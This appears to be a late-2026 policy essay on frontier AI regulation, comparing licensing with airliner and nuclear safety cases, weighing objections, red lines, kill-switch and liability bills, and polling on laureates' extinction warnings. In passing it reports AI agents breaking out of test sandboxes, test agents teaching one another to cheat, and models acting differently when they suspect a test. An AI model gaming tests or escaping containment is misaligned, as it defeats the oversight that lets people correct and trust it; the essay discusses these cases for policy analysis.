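The bills that AI companies draft are a good test of whether they want to be bound, since a company that supports regulation in general may still resist the specific power that would let officials overrule it. In October a bill that Anthropic had circulated among lawmakers leaked to Politico. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that the bill was much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

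### How regulators approve an airliner

Licensing would require developers to prove a model safe first, as aircraft manufacturers do. Before a new type of airliner carries passengers, its manufacturer must convince a regulator, such as the American Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), that no single fault can cause a crash and that any combination of faults that could cause one is "extremely improbable". Regulators usually take this to mean less than once in a billion flight hours.

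No manufacturer could prove with test flights alone that a failure happens less than once in a billion hours. To be 95% confident, it would need about three billion hours without one, which would take a thousand aircraft flying day and night more than 340 years. Engineers instead combine the known failure rates of parts. If an airliner has two independent hydraulic systems that each fail once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 1 in 10 billion.

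*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar system for AI. Regulators would limit the probability of each kind of catastrophe, and developers would have to show that they stay below the limit. One of the paper's illustrative limits is a 1 in 100,000 chance that AI escapes human control. Nuclear regulation already works this way. An American reactor design must keep the expected frequency of core damage below once in 10,000 years, so a hundred reactors exactly at the limit would have about one such accident a century.

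Developers could not yet show that a model meets such a limit. They can run 300,000 tests, and if the model passes them all, that suggests it fails in fewer than 1 in 100,000 tasks. But the result means little if the model behaves differently when it suspects a test. The failure rate also would not give the chance of a catastrophe. At 1 in 100,000, a model that did ten million tasks a day would fail a hundred times a day, and nobody knows how many of those failures could be disastrous.

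Developers also cannot estimate overall risk by multiplying failure rates, as aircraft engineers do. A neural network has no separate parts whose failures they understand, and its safeguards may not fail independently. If one copy of a model checks another, both may miss the same errors. OpenAI's test agents even taught one another to cheat.

| What a regulator needs | For an airliner | For a frontier AI model |
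|---|---|---|
| A limit on catastrophic failure | About one in a billion flight hours | Only proposals |
| A method of showing that the design meets it | Known failure rates of parts | None that works for a whole model |
| Realistic tests | Flights in extreme conditions | Many tests, which a model may recognize |
| An independent check | Government engineers, with some work delegated to the manufacturer | Government institutes and outside groups, mostly by agreement with the company |
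| Control over changes | New approval for major changes | Frequent updates; users can retrain open models |
| A way to withdraw it | Grounding the fleet | Easy for models a company hosts, impossible for downloaded copies |

Wasil and colleagues suggest a further test for hidden motives. Researchers would train two models to give identical answers, one because it follows instructions and the other because it thinks someone is watching. The developer would have to tell them apart by examining their internal workings. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues knew of no technique for doing this that could yet add much to a safety case.

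Regulators could license developers before scientists can calculate the chance of catastrophe, because other parts of a safety case are easier to check today. Inspectors can find out whether a company protects its models from thieves, isolates its test agents from the internet, responds to alarms and has an emergency plan. OpenAI would have had trouble passing such an inspection in June 2026, when its staff let a test continue after a warning.

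It also matters whether the checkers are independent. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the safety work on the 737 MAX, an airliner whose software could push its nose down because of one faulty sensor. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Regulators then grounded the whole fleet, for 20 months in the United States. The crashes show that a licence is unreliable evidence of safety when the applicant does the checking, though the power to withdraw a licence can still prevent further deaths.

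### Arguments against more rules

Opponents of regulation first point to the benefits that people would lose. People blame a regulator for approving a dangerous product, but nobody notices the patients who die while it delays a good one. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs reaching American patients had fallen by more than half after a 1962 law required manufacturers to prove that drugs work, although the decline had begun earlier. That law was a response to thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe deformities in about 10,000 children worldwide. Few were American, because FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey had refused to approve the drug without better evidence.

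So both sides can cite deaths. The harm an AI rule does depends on how long it delays a model and how many models it covers. The 30-day review that Hassabis proposes would delay medical benefits by a month, and only those from the most capable models. A halt of several years would do far more harm, and justifying it would take much stronger evidence of danger.

The next argument is that Chinese companies will not slow down even if American companies do. The most powerful AI would then belong to an authoritarian government, and the world would be no safer. Gan's model gives this some support, since a single cautious lab reduced the risk only about a quarter as much as a common rule did.

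But a rule about sales also applies to foreign companies. A Chinese developer that offers a large model in Europe has the same duties as Google, and China already requires a security assessment before a public launch at home. The objection is stronger against limits on training or internal use, which a country can impose only on companies within its jurisdiction. The United States tries to preserve its lead by restricting exports of advanced chips to China, but some still get through. In early December members of Congress questioned Jensen Huang about Nvidia chips diverted to China through a company called Megaspeed, which he said he had not known about.

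Critics of large technology companies worry that rules will entrench those companies, because Google can afford a hundred compliance lawyers while a start-up may have to choose between a lawyer and an engineer. Something similar happened after the EU's privacy law took effect in 2018. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15% within a week, and that the suppliers' market became 17% more concentrated.

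Legislators have tried to avoid entrenching the largest companies by setting thresholds that exempt smaller ones. A start-up with $20 million in revenue is exempt from the main duties in California and New York. Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor of the original FRONTIER Act, said it would cover only a handful of companies. Licensing carries a greater risk of entrenchment, because companies have reason to lobby an official who can refuse them permission, and the largest companies can lobby most.

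Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent AI assessors, raised a more technical objection, that AI "is hard to measure and it moves faster than any law", according to Capitol Releases. Newsom made a related point when he vetoed California's stricter bill, warning that singling out the largest models could create a "false sense of security" because smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous.

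Freedman concludes that legislators should not fix the tests in a statute, and he supports independent assessors who are accountable for real results. This is a reasonable reply to the objection, since a law can state the goal and let a technical body update the tests, as the SAFE AI Act would. Reporting requirements also produce the data needed for better tests. But the tests' immaturity is a good reason not to let a company claim legal immunity because its model passed them.

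The hardest objection to more rules concerns openly released models, which no regulator can recall. Strict rules on American companies may push users towards foreign models with fewer safeguards. A government can require tests before a domestic company publishes a model's weights, and the EU applies its strictest duties to open models too if they pose a systemic risk. Neither measure stops a developer abroad from publishing a model's weights. For such models, the defences that Narayanan and Kapoor favour, such as secure software and screening of biological orders, will still be necessary whatever rules bind developers.

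### Licensing

A law could require a company to get a licence before it trains a model, before its own staff use the model, or before it releases the model to the public. Licensing at release is the easiest to administer but the least useful against loss of control, since the break-ins of 2026 happened during tests. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, while the SAFE AI Act would also require tests before internal use. Requiring a licence to train would let officials catch dangers earliest, but they would have to judge a model that does not exist yet.

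Any of these would need skilled inspectors. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that an approval requirement is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to test. It adds that with only about five frontier labs, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

The workload looks manageable. If five labs each submitted six models a year and every review took 30 days, CAISI would be running two or three reviews at a time on average. Reviews of internal models would add to the workload, and the agency would have to compete with the labs for staff.

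### Red lines

A red line forbids something outright, so officials do not have to estimate how likely a catastrophe is. The EU already bans a few uses of AI, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asked for an international agreement by the end of 2026. The American refusal makes that deadline almost impossible to meet.

One red line has a counterpart in a US bill. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). Complying would cost developers little, and inspectors could use drills to check that they do. The requirement would work for models on a developer's own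 computers but not for copies on someone else's.

Other red lines are harder to enforce. A ban on AI copying itself without permission could prohibit either the act or the ability to do it. Violations of a ban on the act would be discovered only after they happened, and a ban on the ability could outlaw any model good enough at programming to move files between servers.

Druzin and two colleagues argue that governments already have a duty to act. They treat the precautionary principle, which Bengio also invokes, as a general principle of international law, and combine it with the right to life in human rights treaties. They acknowledge that lawyers still dispute the principle's exact content. Even if a court accepted the argument, its ruling would require a state to do something about the risk without specifying a red line, and the states that most need to act could ignore it.

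### A conditional ban on superintelligence

The *Statement on Superintelligence* would lift its prohibition once scientists broadly agreed that development was safe and the public strongly supported it. Senator Bernie Sanders went further in September 2026 with a bill to ban superintelligence permanently (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). The bill would also create a cabinet-level AI department and pause advanced AI development until new federal safety rules exist (Associated Press, *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''*, 2026).

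The strongest reason for a ban is that a mistake with superintelligence might be impossible to correct, so ordinary penalties would come too late. But it would be hard to know when a company is about to break the law, because superintelligence is a level of ability, and developers often discover what a model can do only after they train it. A workable ban would therefore need to limit something officials can observe earlier, such as computing power or how much AI research is done without people. The SAFE AI Act's limits on the growth of capabilities could serve this purpose without mentioning superintelligence.

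The condition about scientific consensus is also hard to meet. Hinton and LeCun have studied the same technology for decades and still disagree about whether people can control it. If "broad" consensus requires both camps to agree, the conditional ban could last as long as Sanders's permanent one. If it requires only a majority, the outcome depends on which scientists are asked. A ban in one country would leave developers elsewhere free to continue, so supporters would also need a way to verify that other countries comply.

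### Liability with insurance

Liability law doesn't require officials to predict which models are dangerous. But under ordinary negligence law, a victim generally has to prove that the developer was careless, which is difficult when even the developer cannot explain why an agent acted as it did. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Under the act, Hugging Face could have claimed its cleanup costs without proving that OpenAI had designed its sandbox badly. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported that a House Democrat proposed a separate bill in October to make it easier for victims to sue AI developers.

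The Institute for Security and Technology sees liability as the backstop that makes developers face consequences for breaching their other duties, provided that complying with the rules does not give them blanket immunity. It also considers a workable liability standard the hardest part to write. Developers might withdraw useful products if they had to pay for all the harm users caused with a model, but paying only for harm they could have foreseen would give them a reason not to look for dangers.

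American nuclear power shows how compulsory insurance can support such a system. Operators must buy $500 million of cover for each plant. If an accident costs more, all the operators contribute to a shared fund, which brings the total cover to about $16 billion. Every operator therefore has a reason to care about the safety of the others. AI companies could share losses in the same way, which would reduce what they gain from a rival's carelessness.

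But the nuclear scheme also limits what the operators owe, and Congress would have to decide who pays for anything beyond that. In the earlier example of a $20 trillion disaster, a fund of that size would cover less than 0.1% of the damage. The companies could pay for accidents like the break-ins of 2026 many times over, but only rules that apply beforehand could make much difference to a catastrophe on the scale that Hinton and Bengio describe.

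## What the warnings have changed in public opinion and law

The effect of the laureates' warnings on public opinion and law is hard to isolate, because they came out alongside powerful new products and, in 2026, serious incidents. Americans are worried about AI, but there is little evidence in polls that the warnings caused this. Officials have taken more notice of the warnings, but they have rarely done what the laureates asked.

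### Polls since 2023

In April 2023, the polling company YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would cause "the end of the human race on Earth" (YouGov, 2023). It asked again that November. YouGov (2025) compares two later rounds, and YouGov's *Survey* (2026) gives the latest full result.

| Date | People asked | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
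| April 2023 | 20,810 | 19% | 27% | 46% |
| November 2023 | 1,989 | 18% | 25% | 43% |
| March 2025 | not stated | not stated | not stated | 37% |
| June 2025 | 1,112 | 16% | 27% | 43% |
| March–April 2026 | 1,099 | 18% | 27% | 45% |

Concern was therefore about the same in spring 2026 as three years earlier. The smaller polls have a margin of error of about four points, so only the low figure of March 2025 stands out. It came five months after Hinton and Hopfield won the Nobel Prize, when the press was giving Hinton's warnings more attention than ever. The extinction statement of May 2023 did not produce a lasting rise either. But the first poll was taken within two weeks of the Pause letter, so the series has no baseline from before the warnings. Concern might also have fallen further without them.

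Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) includes a longer series, starting in 2021, on the share of Americans who feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. The share was 37% in 2021, 38% in 2022 and 52% in 2023. Since then it has stayed between 50% and 52%, including in June 2026, when Pew asked 3,488 people. Almost the whole increase happened between December 2022 and August 2023. In those eight months, millions of people tried ChatGPT for the first time, OpenAI released GPT-4, and laureates signed the Pause letter and the extinction statement. No poll can show how much of the increase each of these caused. The share did not change noticeably after the later statements, from the red lines call to the Statement on Superintelligence.

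The exception is adults under 30, whose concern rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026. Jobs are a more likely reason for the rise than extinction, since the share of this group who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs grew from 61% to 73% in two years. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports a similar change. The share of all adults who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39%, with the biggest rise among young adults.

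The incidents and warnings of summer 2026 may have had a stronger effect, at least on liberals. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending humanity. By September 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Both groups heard about the same break-ins and the same laureates' warnings, so neither can explain the gap alone. People may be following the politicians on their own side, as President Trump has opposed regulation and most of the stronger bills come from Democrats.

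That same month 73% of Americans said they were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Quinnipiac and YouGov asked different questions, so the gap between this figure and YouGov's 45% doesn't show that concern rose. When Quinnipiac repeated a question from March, about whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives, the answers had hardly changed.

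"Concerned" is also ambiguous, since people can be very concerned about an outcome they think unlikely. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters that asked about likelihood instead. In it, 27% called extinction from AI likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Only about 2% of voters did both. The poll gives politicians little reason to fear losing votes over catastrophic risk.

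Voters may not have needed persuading. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 400 American voters and 120 machine-learning researchers on 18 possible harms from AI. The voters rated the harms as more likely and more severe than the researchers did, and were more likely to want AI development to slow down. If the public was already more worried than most experts, a few alarmed experts had limited room to raise its concern further.

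### The charge that talk of extinction distracts

Some critics object to the attention the warnings get. In June 2023, four weeks after the extinction statement, Nature's editors told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The essay *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes their claim that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender argued in Scientific American that hype about the end of humanity also benefits the companies by drawing attention away from harm their products already do, such as biased decisions. A committee of Britain's House of Lords later said that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* quotes a harsher criticism, that rich countries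 worry about future suffering "while remaining ignorant of actual suffering" in poorer ones.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of this charge in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and 1,500 of them British, and assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups read five news headlines with short introductions, about either AI's threat to humanity's existence, its present harms or its benefits. The fourth read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' texts would differ only in topic. Everyone then rated what AI could do, and in the later experiments they also rated how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter.

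Headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Concern about present harms rose slightly in the first experiment and did not clearly change in the third, which is evidence against the claim that extinction warnings distract people from those harms. In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That difference just missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests, and the third experiment, with 4,800 people, did not reproduce it. People in every group thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

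This is good evidence that concern about catastrophic risk does not displace concern about present harms in a reader's mind, at least in the minutes after reading. It is weaker evidence about parliaments and newspapers, which have limited time and space and were the critics' main worry. In the 30 days before he vetoed a bill about catastrophic risk in September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed 17 others on generative AI, including several on deepfakes. The state's legislators evidently managed to work on both, though one state's example does not settle the matter.

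The headlines in the Zurich experiments did not come from laureates, so the experiments did not test whether a Nobel Prize makes a warning more persuasive. The closest evidence is about climate change. In 2024 the psychologist Bojana Većkalov and colleagues told people in 27 countries that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. Participants then estimated that agreement more accurately and became slightly more worried, but their support for public action did not directly increase. AI scientists are far more divided, so a message about their views would probably have less effect.

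In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, the campaigners Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that messages about extinction have not produced "sustained mobilization", partly because people avoid thinking about death and cannot relate the threat to their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 people and recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health. Such messages may win more support for regulating AI, but voters won over by fear of unemployment might be satisfied by a law that does nothing about the risk of losing control of AI.

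### The six-month pause that did not happen

The Pause letter of March 2023 collected more than 30,000 signatures, but no leading laboratory is known to have paused because of it. In April, Sam Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not "for some time", but he was describing the company's existing plans, and he complained that the letter lacked technical detail. In May, Google said it was training Gemini, its competitor to GPT-4. No government imposed the moratorium that the signatories had wanted as a fallback.

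In April 2023, twelve members of the European Parliament working on the AI Act answered the open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" with a letter of their own. They disagreed with its more alarmist statements but agreed that powerful AI needed "significant political attention", promised to write rules for it into the Act, and called for a world summit. The Act now contains such rules. "Pause Giant AI Experiments" probably sped up this work but did not start it, since European governments had already begun to discuss general-purpose AI in 2022, and ChatGPT would have forced them to address it anyway.

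The influence of the one-sentence statement that followed in May is easier to trace, perhaps because it asked for so little. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read it out in her annual address that September. Britain held the first AI safety summit in November, which led to Bengio's international assessment. The laureates share the credit with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who also signed the statement, and politicians may be more impressed when a company calls its own product dangerous than when a professor does.

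### California's SB 1047

In 2024 Hinton and Bengio backed Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, a bill covering AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers of these models would have had to take reasonable care to prevent disasters, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors every year. The state could have sued a developer whose model caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill.

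In August, Hinton, Bengio, Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig wrote to the state's leaders that the bill was the "bare minimum for effective regulation". OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, as did Nancy Pelosi, a former speaker of the US House of Representatives, and LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio. The bill passed both houses, but the state senate had already approved an earlier version by 32 votes to 1 in May, before the letter. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, nine days before Hinton won his Nobel Prize, so nobody can know whether the title would have helped.

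In his veto message, Newsom rejected the bill's method but agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting. He then convened a group of experts that included the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed SB 53, which drew on their advice. The new law kept the focus on catastrophic risk and the whistleblower protections but dropped the shutdown requirement, the audits and the special liability for disasters.

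Hinton and Bengio can take some credit for getting a state to legislate on catastrophic risk. Without the fight over SB 1047 there would have been no expert group, and probably no SB 53 in 2025. But the form of the law came from that group and from what companies would accept, as most large developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily. Hinton had asked for legislation "with real teeth" and did not get it. Illinois brought back the yearly audits in 2026.

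### Red lines by the end of 2026

The deadline in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* is less than a month away, and governments have reached no international agreement. Within days of the call, Kratsios, speaking for the White House at the United Nations, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI, and he repeated the refusal a year later. Some limits were already in place before the call. The EU bans several uses of AI, and the presidents of the United States and China agreed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025, also predates the call.

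On 24 November 2026 António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). His request renews the demand and in effect moves its deadline to late 2027. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue it.

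International interest grew in 2026, but incidents and warnings from AI executives seem to have done more than the laureates to cause it. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported in September that fear of catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the agenda for the two presidents' next meeting. The report came two months after the break-in at Hugging Face and two days after Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, also treat company leaders' warnings as the reason for urgent legal work. Laureates had been asking for such work for three years, and it was useful that their drafts and proposals were ready when governments became interested.

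### Whether people stop listening

Repeated alarms can become less effective. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes in the United States killed more people in places with more false alarms, presumably because residents had learned to ignore the sirens. However, when the geographers Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter questioned people in South Carolina who had lived through unnecessary hurricane evacuation orders in 1996, few said the experience would affect whether they left next time. People seem to forgive a false alarm if they can see that the danger was real but missed them.

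AI warnings differ from both because most of them have no date, so they never clearly turn out to be false. The more likely danger is that people get used to them. YouGov's figures partly fit this, since concern about extinction fell from 46% to 37% in two years without a disaster. But it was back at 43% by June 2025, a year before the public learned that agents had broken out of tests. No published poll has tracked trust in the laureates. In a Quinnipiac poll, 74% of Americans said they have little or no trust in the executives who give similar warnings, and some of that distrust may extend to laureates who sign statements alongside them.

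Specific predictions carry more risk for a scientist's reputation. In 2019 OpenAI held back GPT-2 for fear of misuse, then released it in full nine months later without obvious harm, and sceptics have cited the episode ever since. They also cite Hinton's forecast about radiologists. His and Bengio's warnings about agents that cheat and seek access have fared better, because people could compare them with events in 2026.

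People can also dismiss a warning because it worked. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing software before the year 2000, little went wrong when the date arrived, and many people decided that the danger had been invented. If rules on AI prevent a catastrophe, the laureates who asked for them may face the same disbelief, and polls will not show whether their warnings were mistaken or effective.
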